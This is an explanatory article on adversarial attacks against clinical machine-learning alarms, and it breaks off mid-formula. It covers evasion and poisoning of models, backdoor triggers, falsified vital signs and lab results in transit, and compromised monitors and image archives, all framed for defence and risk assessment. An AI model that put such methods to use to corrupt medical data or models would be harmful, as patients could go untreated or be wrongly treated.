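# Adversarial manipulation of machine learning in clinical alarm and monitoring systems

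## Clinical alarms that learn from data, and what manipulating them means

A clinical alarm is meant to bring someone to a patient who may need help. Older alarms compare one measurement with a fixed limit and sound when, for example, the heart rate passes 130 beats a minute. Hospitals have since added alarms that use machine learning. These rely on a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients. The model combines many measurements and estimates how likely a new patient is to have a given condition. Similar models now rank X-rays for reading and check heartbeats on a watch.

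Adversarial manipulation is the deliberate alteration of such a model's inputs or training data to produce the output the manipulator wants. Many people submit data in a hospital, and Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that submitting data to a running model can be enough to influence its behaviour, without access to the model or the computers that host it.

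### Four families of system

The systems fall into four families. Many models in the first family target sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill within days, and early treatment helps.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis and deterioration scores | Vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and notes from the electronic record | A risk score, and an alert when it crosses a threshold | Ward nurses, doctors, rapid response teams |
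| Intensive care alarms | Continuous signals from bedside monitors, such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen | A decision to sound, rank or hold back an alarm | The bedside nurse, often within a minute |
| Image triage | X-rays and scans | A flag, or a place in the reading queue | A radiologist |
| Wearables and home monitors | Pulse, heart rhythm, movement or glucose from a sensor on the body | A notice that a reading looks abnormal | The wearer first, a clinician perhaps later |

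How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what the last column shows. In intensive care the nurse has little time to check, and when a model wrongly holds back an alarm, nothing at the bedside shows the error. Image triage leaves more room for error because a radiologist normally reads the scan in the end. It is also uncertain how much the reading order matters. According to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the LungIMPACT trial, a randomised trial in five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, found no significant cut in the time from chest X-ray to cancer diagnosis when software flagged abnormal films for early review. Wrong flags may therefore make little difference too, although the trial did not test that, and the effect might be larger for a film moved to the end of a long queue. Wearables have the weakest safeguard,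 because often no clinician checks the output and the person who wants a particular result also controls the sensor.

### One patient's data, from sensor to retraining

A woman is recovering from bowel surgery on an ordinary ward, in a hospital that uses a model to score patients' risk of sepsis. A nurse clips an oxygen sensor to her finger and takes her temperature, and someone draws blood. Someone could already interfere with the data at this point, without any computer skill. Putting the sensor on someone else's finger or swapping the blood sample gives the model another person's data, whether by accident or on purpose.

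Her readings then cross the hospital network to the electronic record, and flaws in devices or networks can let an outsider change them on the way. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that record systems in the United States had no universally shared way to verify that a message arrived unaltered. Images may travel further. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot* describes a pilot in which hospitals send scans from their local systems to a shared platform. The platform forwards each scan to the AI product for that body part and type of image, and the product returns an interpreted image. Each handover makes data integrity (the assurance that nobody has altered the data without authority) depend on one more organisation's system.

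The patient's record holds her measurements alongside entries that people have typed. An employee with an ordinary login can add or change a value, and the entry will look normal.

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes how machine learning models work in radiology, and clinical alarms follow the same pattern. During training, an algorithm fits a function that maps data from past cases to their labels (here, sepsis or no sepsis). In use, that function turns a new patient's data into a score on a continuous scale, and a cutoff determines whether the score triggers an alert. Clinical or business concerns often determine the cutoff more than technical ones do. Anyone who can move the cutoff can change every patient's alerts without altering the data or the model.

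If the score crosses the cutoff, an alert goes to a phone or a screen, where a fault or an intruder could delay it. A doctor examines the woman and either starts antibiotics or dismisses the alert, which is called an override. Either decision goes into the record.

Months later, her stay may become training data. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend continuously checking a deployed model against a sample of cases labelled by people, and retraining it on recent data when performance drops. Some developers retrain on a schedule instead. To use her stay for retraining, someone must decide whether she "had sepsis". That label may come from her diagnosis codes, but Finlayson and colleagues observed that most of the data in American electronic records exists to justify payments. The alert may also affect the label, creating a feedback loop, because early antibiotics can prevent the illness that would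 have confirmed the alert. Both distortions occur without an attacker, but an attacker could corrupt the next version of the model by manipulating the same labels.

All these points together, from fingertip to label, make up the system's attack surface.

### Evasion, poisoning and the threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary. It first divides attacks by whether they happen while the model is learning or after it has gone into use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists both kinds among the threats to AI-enabled products.

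Evasion comes after. The model is finished and stays as it is, and the attacker changes the input to get a wrong output. Write x for a patient's data, s(x) for the score and t for the cutoff, and suppose the patient is ill and the alert ought to sound, so that s(x) ≥ t. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

s(x + δ) < t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε the largest change the attacker can afford. To cause a false alert, start from a well patient and turn the inequality round. The patient's actual condition has to stay the same throughout, or the new score would simply be correct. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, a 2024 paper on heart-signal models, builds the same condition into its definition: the perturbation is small and leaves the meaning of the input alone, yet the output is badly wrong.

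Researchers first studied deep networks with images, and they used the limit ε to keep changes too small for people to see. Patient records need a different limit, because people don't check a potassium value for faint noise but would notice a diastolic blood pressure higher than the systolic. Vassilev and colleagues report an equivalent problem in network security, where methods borrowed from images tend to produce inputs that could not exist. A realistic attack on a sepsis score therefore has to keep the data physiologically plausible, which is a tighter constraint than keeping the changes small.

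Poisoning comes before or between versions. Let A stand for the training procedure and D for the training data, so that the model is f = A(D). An attacker who slips a set of false records P into the data obtains

f′ = A(D ∪ P)

and f′ is faulty even on inputs nobody has touched. (Altering or relabelling existing records works the same way.) The patient who comes to harm may arrive a year later with perfectly genuine data. Some poisoning degrades the model for everybody. Targeted poisoning spoils it for a few chosen cases, and a backdoor is a planted fault that shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input.

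Calling a model "vulnerable" requires a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker may want to put a system out of use, make it give wrong results or extract private information. The attacker may control the training data, labels, model, program code or inputs, and sometimes can only submit queries and see the answers. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and many gray-box cases fall in between. White-box tests show the worst case, while black-box attacks are more practical.

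Experiments that Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues ran in 2018 show the difference. They built three image classifiers on public data, for diabetic eye disease (91.0% accuracy), collapsed lung (94.9%) and melanoma (87.6%). White-box changes too faint to see reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%. For the black-box test, the team prepared altered images against a separately trained model and then tried them on the original. Accuracy fell to 0.01% for the eye images, 15.1% for the chest X-rays and 37.9% for the skin photographs. Visible patches also worked. When the team instead pasted in patches from ordinary pictures of the wrong class, as a control, accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the picture does not in itself explain the result. The black-box test was still generous to the attacker, because both models shared an architecture and the attacker could edit each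 digital image before it reached the model, which is most of the difficulty in a hospital.

### Malice, faults and drift

Most wrong alerts have innocent causes. One is sensor error, as when an electrode works loose and the heart trace fills with noise. Another is distribution shift, where the data the system receives no longer resemble its training data. Kulkarni and colleagues separate three forms. The patients may change, for instance by growing older on average. A disease may become more or less common, as in an epidemic. Or the link between data and diagnosis may change, as when a hospital revises its protocol for what counts as a case.

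A tool can also simply be inaccurate, even when nothing has changed. Fortune (2025) reported that factual errors from an AI tool in the NHS reached a patient's record, although the rules for tools of that class require a clinician to review the output first. No attack was involved, and Vassilev and colleagues place flaws of this kind outside their taxonomy.

Intent distinguishes manipulation from accident or innocent choice, but it generally does not show in the data. Carefully computed noise is a partial exception, because it almost never arises by chance, so an investigator who finds it can infer that someone made it deliberately. Yet researchers no longer limit the term "adversarial" to such noise. Samuel Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) adopts the view that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, however ordinary it looks. Examples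 would include a mole photograph that a dermatologist picks from six as the most likely to win approval, and a heartbeat that the wearer of a monitor records during the calmest minute of the day. No test on the image or the trace could distinguish these from innocent choices.

When asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" and ranked dataset shift and models that fit accidental patterns above them. That ranking still looks right for most hospitals. Research on attacks is still useful, because the changes an attacker can make on purpose are often ones that a new scanner or patient group could cause in a milder form.

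### What interference does to the alerts

Three quantities describe an alarm's performance. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert sounds. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom the alert does not sound. Positive predictive value, which is what staff experience, is the share of alerts that concern patients with the condition.

Take 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The alert sounds for 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Among the 950 others it sounds wrongly for one in ten, which makes 95. So

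positive predictive value = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Seven in ten of the model's sepsis alerts are wrong, even though its performance figures are respectable, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by nineteen to one. Interference could lower these figures one at a time.

| | True alerts | Missed patients | False alerts | All alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
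| Normal running | 40 | 10 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| Specificity falls to 85% | 40 | 10 | about 143 | about 183 | about 22% |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 30 | 20 | 95 | 125 | 24% |

The second row shows a flood, in which staff handle about 48 extra alerts without finding any more patients with sepsis. Each false alert requires a walk to the bedside and may lead to a blood test or a course of unnecessary antibiotics. Staff who learn that nearly four in five alerts are false may well respond more slowly to the rest, which would make the 40 true alerts less useful. An attacker could therefore cause staff to miss patients whom the model correctly flagged.

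The third row shows direct harm, since twice as many patients with sepsis go unflagged. The total number of alerts falls by just 7%, so a ward that only counted its alerts would hardly notice.

Checking overall accuracy is a poor safeguard against either. Kulkarni and colleagues give an example of a classifier that is right on 85 of 100 cases but finds only half of the ten positive ones. In the sepsis example, the alarm normally classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, or 89.5%. Someone who silenced it completely would raise its accuracy to 95%, because an alarm that never sounds is right for 950 of them.

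All these are averages, too. An attack on one chosen patient would leave every figure in the table almost exactly where it was.

### Who might want to

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in the journal *Science*, gave the first prominent account of the motives for such attacks. It began with billing. American insurers use software, much of it machine learning, to approve or refuse claims, so those who submit claims have a strong incentive to learn what gets approved. Some commit outright fraud, which the article put at $250 billion a year. Others "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. In the article's best example, doctors choose among accurate codes to suit the algorithm. The website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to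 enter the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, instead of the code for the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse claims that combined the two codes.

From there, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues reasoned that a company might doctor the scans or wearable readings taken after treatment in a drug trial. Similarly, a physician who is certain that a patient needs an opioid might add phrases to the record to secure approval when an insurer's risk model would otherwise reject the request. The 2018 preprint had also listed insurers, which could gain by making mildly positive images look negative and so paying for fewer operations.

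This argument is persuasive for claims and trials, but less so for bedside alarms, where nobody earns a fee from false readings. Manipulating sepsis scores would need another motive, such as extortion. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports a talk by Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, who imagined a future criminal corrupting a small part of a hospital's data and offering to sell the list of what is genuine. The scheme is speculative, but its logic is sound enough, because a few false records would make all the others doubtful.

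In 2019, Finlayson thought sabotage was unlikely. He noted that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, and few people had wanted to do it. This is a fair argument about individuals who might want to injure strangers, but it is weaker for a hostile state or criminal gang that wants to shut down a whole hospital.

Insiders need the least skill because their jobs already give them access to the data, and they need not intend any harm. An exhausted staff member may want fewer alarms on a night shift, and a manager may want fewer recorded cases so that the unit looks better. Patients may also want a particular result, such as a normal heart rhythm to show an employer or an abnormal one to get treatment.

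A question from Finlayson's FAQ sorts these cases better than a list of possible attackers would: do the people who send in the data want the same thing as the people who run the algorithm? On a hospital ward they mostly do, but a claimant and an insurer often do not, and neither do the wearer of a wearable device and whoever pays for the wearer's care.

### The record of real attacks

As of early December 2026, no hospital, regulator or news organisation appears to have confirmed a deliberate attack on a machine learning model in clinical use. In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that advanced attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, wrote that such techniques had made no significant impact in the real world in any field.

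Other fields now have cases of manipulation, and Vassilev and colleagues collected the prominent ones up to 2025. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, an American identity service, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, many by people seeking unemployment benefits. In 2016, users took less than a day to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Attackers have also tried to poison Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. None of these cases concerns health care, but the three poisoning targets all kept updating on data that outsiders supplied, which is relevant to hospitals.

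Readers can mistake some descriptions of attacks on medical AI for reports of real incidents. Karolinska Institutet (2026), the Swedish medical university, published an interview about a paper in which coordinated impostors feed scripted histories to an AI note-taker. The researchers call this "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident". AI Security Wire's web page *Incident Report* asserts that an NHS trust confirmed in May 2026 that somebody had tampered with chest X-rays on their way to an AI system. The page is unsigned and does not name the trust or link to a source. No NHS statement, regulator's statement or press report appears to support the claim, so it should not count as a case.

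Extortion attacks on services that supply data to such models have certainly happened. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood and tissue for NHS organisations. TechNadu's *2024 NHS Ransomware Attack Still Causes Healthcare Disruption* names the Qilin ransomware group, reports 122 patient safety incidents and describes staff still copying out laboratory results by hand in early 2026. East Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust's *Synnovis data incident* says the stolen data on the trust's own patients contained no test results. Nobody is known to have tampered with a model. But a sepsis score that depends on blood results performs worse when those results stop arriving, and an attacker can cause this without knowing the score exists.

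It is hard to judge how reassuring the absence of recorded attacks should be. An investigator needs the original data for comparison to prove tampering, so Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured. A hospital without one would probably attribute a manipulated score to ordinary error. A real attack also may not resemble the laboratory ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers identified 100 adversarial web pages among 4,600 that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred the pictures without using any optimisation.

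## How false data can reach the model

A clinical model never examines a patient. It works on numbers and images that other machines have produced and passed along, and a fault or an intruder anywhere on that path can change them. Let x be the patient's correct measurements, and let h stand for everything between the bedside and the model, such as sensors, networks and databases. The model receives h(x), so the alert sounds when

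s(h(x)) ≥ t

Someone who interferes with h can set off or stop the alert without changing the score function s or the cutoff t. The developer could then retest the model on stored cases, get the same accuracy as before and conclude that nothing was wrong.

This is evasion, but it takes less knowledge of machine learning than the image experiments did. An attacker who can write to the data stream can replace a whole value, and choosing the false value takes only basic clinical knowledge, such as knowing that blood pressure tends to fall in sepsis. Researchers have tested this route with a blood glucose meter that feeds a prediction model.

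Combining many measurements gives some protection against false data, but less when several of them come from the same source. Suppose a sepsis score uses heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level from one bedside monitor, plus lactate from the laboratory. If an intruder alters only the lactate result, the other four readings may contradict it. But an intruder who controls the monitor can falsify all four of its readings so that they agree with each other.

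### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor without machine learning, from a Chinese manufacturer. Hospitals in the United States and the European Union use it to display vital signs. It can also send its readings to a central station and other hospital systems, where a model could use them as input.

On January 30, 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published warnings about the Contec CMS8000 patient monitor. The FDA described three flaws in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). An outsider might control the monitor remotely or stop it working. The software contained a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into the device, which is unrelated to the backdoors that poisoning plants in a model. Once connected to the internet, the monitor also collected patient data and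 sent them outside the hospital. The third flaw mainly affects privacy, but the first two threaten data integrity, and the FDA listed corrupted data among the possible results. CISA warned in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to a patient's vital signs.

Both agencies added that an attacker could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on one network at the same time. Staff often spot a faulty monitor because its readings differ from those of nearby monitors, but this comparison won't reveal the problem if readings across the whole ward shift together. A hospital tracking a model's sepsis scores might even mistake the shift for a real change in its patients.

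The FDA knew of no cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths related to the flaws. CISA had no reports of public exploitation when it revised its advisory, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, in February 2025. These statements depend on how thoroughly anyone looked for incidents, and some owners may not have known they had the device because resellers, including Epsimed, put their own names on it. Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens told SC Media that precise numbers were hard to pin down and that rebranded monitors might have gone to outpatient clinics and private homes.

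The FDA also asked staff to look for mismatches between the vital signs on the screen and the patient's actual state. A nurse at the bedside can do this, but a model that receives the same readings over the network cannot check them against the patient.

At first Contec had no software update to fix the flaw. The FDA told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks and to stop using any that depended on remote monitoring. By July 2, 2025, Contec had produced an update that removed the monitors' networking functions, so only someone in the room can see the readings. This addresses remote attacks, but it also stops the monitors from sending data to a model. A hospital that wanted to keep scoring those patients would have to buy other monitors or ask nurses to type in the readings, which could introduce typing errors and false entries.

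### Backdoor or careless design

Within days, researchers at the security company Claroty disputed the agencies' central claim. They had bought a CMS8000 and studied its software. In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* they concluded that the supposed backdoor was most likely an insecure design.

The agencies were suspicious because the monitor's software contained a fixed internet address, to which the monitor sent data and from which it could fetch updates. Claroty's team found the same address printed in the manuals of Contec and its resellers, with instructions to assign it to the hospital's own central station. On this reading, Contec meant its monitors to connect to a computer inside the hospital and carelessly chose an address that belongs to the public internet. As far as the researchers could establish, an update started only when someone pressed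 a button on the device.

CISA kept its position. In its February revision, it added another flaw, which it credited to Claroty and also classified as hidden functionality.

Claroty's view of Contec's motive is more convincing, because a manufacturer planning secret access would be unlikely to print the address in its manual. But the manuals don't prove what Contec intended, and Claroty acknowledged that other intelligence might change the assessment. Contec's intent affects how urgently a hospital should act and whether it should distrust the company's other products.

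The argument about the address matters much less for the integrity of the data. Claroty called the design a major risk and advised hospitals to replace the monitors unless Contec changed the software. Claroty's researchers had already shown at a conference in 2022 that they could fake a patient's vital signs on one of the monitors, or disable it as an extortionist might. The argument also doesn't affect a separate flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity by CISA, that could let an outsider take control of a monitor over the network.

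### What researchers falsified in 2018

Two teams publicly demonstrated false readings in August 2018, within three days of each other.

The first team came from the University of California's San Diego and Davis campuses and included an emergency physician and an anaesthetist in training. It studied Health Level Seven (HL7), the standards that hospital systems use to exchange results. According to UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018), the data often crossed hospital networks unencrypted, and the networks required no password. The researchers worked on a test system built from laboratory devices, computers and servers, not in a working hospital. They assumed that the attacker already had a computer between the laboratory machine and the record system.

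From there, the team changed normal blood results on their way to the record. In one test they made the results look like a diabetic emergency, and in another like dangerously low potassium. The treatment for either could kill a healthy person. The team had automated the changes, so the method could in principle affect many patients.

The demonstration was about misleading doctors and did not involve a model. But false data could also affect a sepsis score, because the score is calculated from the same record. A doctor who sees an alarming result for a patient who looks well may repeat the test, whereas the score will include the result as recorded.

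Two days later, Douglas McKee of the security company McAfee gave the second demonstration, *80 to 0 in under 5 seconds* (2018), at DEF CON. He falsified the heart rate shown at a central monitoring station, the screen from which staff watch many patients at once. The monitor and the station both dated from the mid-2000s, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flaw in medical devices might allow hackers to change patient vital signs*. The attacker also had to reach the patient's own monitor, according to a news report copied in MalwareTips' *Hackers can falsify patient vitals*. Anyone standing there could cause similar confusion by moving a sensor. The more general finding was that the central station accepted readings from equipment that should not have been sending them.

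Some of the changes the California team asked for have since been made. The team recommended FHIR, a newer exchange standard that allows encryption, and since 2023 US law has required makers of new connected devices to plan for security before selling them. However, older equipment remains in use, and newer equipment has its own flaws. In 2025, seven years after the demonstrations, CISA found that the CMS8000 sent patient data unencrypted by default.

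In October 2025 EDAN, another monitor maker, began recalling a central monitoring system after a letter from the FDA about potential cybersecurity issues (RecallCheck, *FDA Recall #Z-1150-2026*). The same letter prompted EDAN to recall its bedside monitors (AI Analytics, *FDA recall Z-1154-2026*, 2026).

Better message standards also solve only part of the problem. Encryption and a digital signature let the receiving system confirm that a reading came from a particular monitor and that nobody changed it on the way. This would have stopped the 2018 attack on laboratory results, but it would not stop an intruder who controls the monitor, because the monitor would sign the false readings too.

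### Image archives

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which sends them to radiologists' screens and often to triage software. Anyone who can write to the archive can therefore change the images that both receive. Researchers have shown that altered CT scans can mislead both radiologists and software.

In November 2026, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported that one such archive, made by Intelerad Medical Systems, had been recalled. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, then modify or delete study data and lock legitimate users out. Intelerad was telling hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches. These details call for some caution because they come from Yesil's short blog post and not from the FDA's notice. The post mentions no case of an attacker actually doing this.

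A comparable but better documented case is FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026), which concerns GE HealthCare software that displays mammograms and other images. Radiology Business' *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers* quotes the FDA's explanation that exposed login details could let an unauthorised person affect the system's availability "and/or manipulate data". The HIPAA Journal's *FDA Issues Recall Notice for GE HealthCare Centricity Universal Viewer* adds that GE found the flaw in routine testing, that an attacker would need physical access and that nobody had reported an attack.

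Many medical device recalls are corrections to equipment that stays in use. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait Core* (2026) concerns a security flaw in patient-monitoring software. Class 2 is the middle of the FDA's three grades, for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm or carry a remote chance of serious harm. The recall covers 11 units, and GE told customers they could keep using them. The FDA listed the serial numbers and countries involved, but not the models or other systems that receive data from those units, so a hospital has to identify those itself.

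Other archives have needed security fixes. Sectra (2025) told customers about a critical vulnerability it had found while developing its own software, and knew of no exploitation. INFINITT's archive could let an attacker upload malicious files, and CISA warned in *INFINITT Healthcare INFINITT PACS* that working exploits were already public.

Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) describes a flaw in a server used to label medical images for training models. Anyone who could reach the server could write files to it without logging in. CISA has added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, but that does not mean that anyone changed a label or that the victims were hospitals. Intruders often want a server for its computing power or as a way into the rest of the network. Still, someone with that access could in principle have poisoned a future model, so developers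 who ran an exposed server have reason to check their labels against a clean copy.

### Slow repairs and faster discovery

A patch protects a device only after the hospital installs it. Hodson (2026) reported that hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, and that 53% of the equipment has critical vulnerabilities. The figures come from an announcement by Siemens Healthineers, which had just won a contract to develop a patching tool and so had a reason to stress the problem. At that average pace, a hospital would have finished installing Contec's July 2025 patch in November 2026.

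Hospitals delay updates partly because security teams lack staff and clinicians fear disruption to their work. Contec's patch also needed specialised expertise to install. Some machines cannot take updates at all. In 2018, UC San Diego noted that many devices still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and that some were too old to upgrade.

Hospitals also relax their defences on purpose. In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven told Zorz (2026) that ward computers stay logged in for a whole shift, and that "break-glass" access lets clinicians open a record first and account for it afterwards. This is sensible when a delay could kill a patient, but a false entry may then be recorded under the name of a nurse who was not at the computer.

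AI has made security flaws much quicker to find. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reported that the number found in popular technology products was on course to double within a year. Bruce's *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon had found a flaw exposing sensitive data in a hospital product used worldwide. Google did not name the product's maker. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that in November an AI model found serious flaws in Java, a programming language used in a great many products. Hospitals then had to search their networks and medical devices for affected software. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association knew of no disruption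 beyond the work of responding.

There is weaker evidence that AI is finding flaws in the devices themselves. GE found its viewer flaw in routine testing, and the FDA gave "software design" as the cause of the Portrait recall without stating how the flaw was found. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) provides the closest evidence, but it covers embedded software in connected devices generally. Medical devices run such software, so the surge has probably begun to reach them, even if few public notices credit AI yet.

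The effort needed to find flaws matters especially for old equipment. In a 2018 conference abstract, McKee observed that researchers had paid little attention to the unusual protocols that medical devices use. That neglect gave the devices some protection, since few attackers would spend months on an obscure monitor. AI removes much of the work for both manufacturers and attackers. Manufacturers can use it to find flaws first, but with a repair time of 491 days, an attacker who finds the same flaw a year later may still be able to exploit it.

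### Lost data and altered data

An attack on a hospital's systems can make data unavailable or wrong. The best-known cause of unavailable data is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and its harm is well documented. The attack on Synnovis delayed blood results across NHS organisations, and Hodson lists cancelled procedures, a return to paper records and diverted ambulances among the effects of attacks elsewhere. Radiology departments have become particularly vulnerable targets, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026).

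Nothing similar exists for silent alteration. The evidence consists of laboratory demonstrations, and of recalls and warnings about what an attacker could do. 24x7's *Hospitals reject more medical devices cybersecurity index finds* summarises a survey by the security company RunSafe, in which 24% of health care organisations reported attacks or exploited flaws involving medical devices, and 80% of those incidents disrupted care. The survey is weak evidence of tampering, because a disruption could equally be a monitor that stopped working or one that displayed false numbers.

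Part of the difference lies in how the two attacks work. An extortionist has to announce the attack in order to collect the money, while someone who alters a reading usually succeeds only if nobody notices. Public records will therefore include most serious ransomware attacks and miss an unknown share of alterations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that hospitals would recognise one alteration in ten. The chance that n separate alterations all escape notice is then

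0.9ⁿ

which is about 35% for ten alterations and 4% for thirty. Under that assumption an empty record is quite compatible with a handful of cases but would be surprising if there had been dozens. If hospitals would recognise only one in a hundred, thirty alterations would all go unnoticed 74% of the time. So the missing cases are mild evidence that tampering is rare, and how mild depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured.

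Lost data can also turn into false data without further action by the attacker, because many models fill a gap with the patient's last result or a typical value. If ransomware stops laboratory results overnight, such a model may keep calculating a sepsis score from yesterday's lactate, and a patient whose lactate has since doubled will still look stable on the screen.

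## Bedside alarms and wearable monitors

A heart monitor produces hundreds of numbers a second, while a laboratory result reaches a model as one number every few hours. This difference affects what a model can do with the data and how someone could falsify them.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes a healthy beat as a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a tall spike called the QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as the lower chambers recover. Bedside monitors usually also record a pulse waveform, which shows blood arriving after each beat, using a light sensor on the finger or a catheter in an artery. Glucose sensors give a reading only about every five minutes. Ten seconds from one ECG lead, at 250 samples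 a second, contain 2,500 numbers, more than a glucose sensor produces in a week.

A conventional alarm extracts a few features from the ECG trace and applies a rule to them. The alarm for asystole, a stopped heart, sounds when no QRS complex appears for four seconds. The alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm, sounds after five or more beats that start in the lower chambers at over 100 a minute.

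A learned model works directly on the samples. Most ECG models are convolutional networks, which compare short templates with every stretch of the trace and record where each one fits. Later layers combine these matches into longer patterns, such as irregular gaps between beats, and the last layer turns the patterns into a score for each diagnosis. Training adjusts the templates until the scores agree with the labels, so some may match patterns that no cardiologist would use.

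Such a model adds up thousands of small contributions, so a change too faint to notice at any one point can still shift the total if it runs along the whole trace. This is much harder with a glucose trace. When a prediction rests on a short run of readings, an attacker generally has to alter them by amounts that a person checking them would notice.

### Silencing false alarms

Most alarms in intensive care are false. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, cited reports that false-alarm rates are as high as 86% and that only 2% to 9% of alarms are important for managing the patient. The noise slows the staff's response and disturbs patients' sleep. The monitors cause part of the problem. According to *Integrating Physiological Data Artifacts Detection With Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they use relatively simple proprietary methods to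 deal with disturbed signals.

Clifford and colleagues announced a public competition, the 2015 PhysioNet challenge, to find a better way to filter out false alarms. They collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, and experts judged whether each alarm was true or false. Each record held two ECG leads and at least one pulse waveform. All the alarms had already sounded, and the competitors' programs had to identify which ones a filter should have suppressed.

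The organisers supplied a simple filter program as a starting point. It checks whether the blood pressure signal is clean enough to use and, if so, calculates the heart rate from it. If that rate contradicts the alarm, the program suppresses the alarm. The program treats asystole differently because a stopped heart produces no pulse, and the quality check may classify a missing pulse as a bad signal. It suppresses an asystole alarm only when it finds a good, regular pulse.

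The scoring rule contained the main design choice:

score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

Here TP is the number of true alarms the filter kept, TN the false alarms it suppressed, FP the false alarms it let through and FN the true alarms it suppressed. Suppose 100 alarms sound, 30 of them true, and a filter keeps all 30 and suppresses 56 of the 70 false ones. Its score is 86%. Letting three more false alarms through would lower the score to 83%, while suppressing three true alarms instead would lower it to 74%.

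A penalty of five to one may be too light. In VTaC, a later collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms, 1,441 were genuine. On those figures, a filter that lets every alarm through scores 28.6%, and one that silences every alarm scores 33.3%. The formula therefore ranks silencing every alarm slightly above not filtering at all, much as plain accuracy favoured a silenced sepsis alarm.

The winning scores were 81.39 for programs that had to respond immediately and 85.04 for programs that could use another 30 seconds of data. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winning immediate filters suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones, while those given the extra 30 seconds suppressed 80% and 1%. Waiting prevents most of the dangerous errors, in which a true alarm is suppressed, but 30 seconds is a long delay for a patient in cardiac arrest.

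Recent filters perform better than earlier ones and don't delay the alarm. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports a score of 85.08 on VTaC using only the ten seconds before each alarm. The network was also trained to reconstruct a physically plausible arterial pressure wave. This penalises patterns that come from a disturbed ECG, because a real tachycardia also affects blood pressure, while a loose electrode does not.

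### The risk that comes with a filter

Let r(x) = 1 when the monitor's ordinary rule is met. A plain alarm then sounds whenever r(x) = 1. With a learned filter, it sounds only when

r(x) = 1 and s(x) ≥ t

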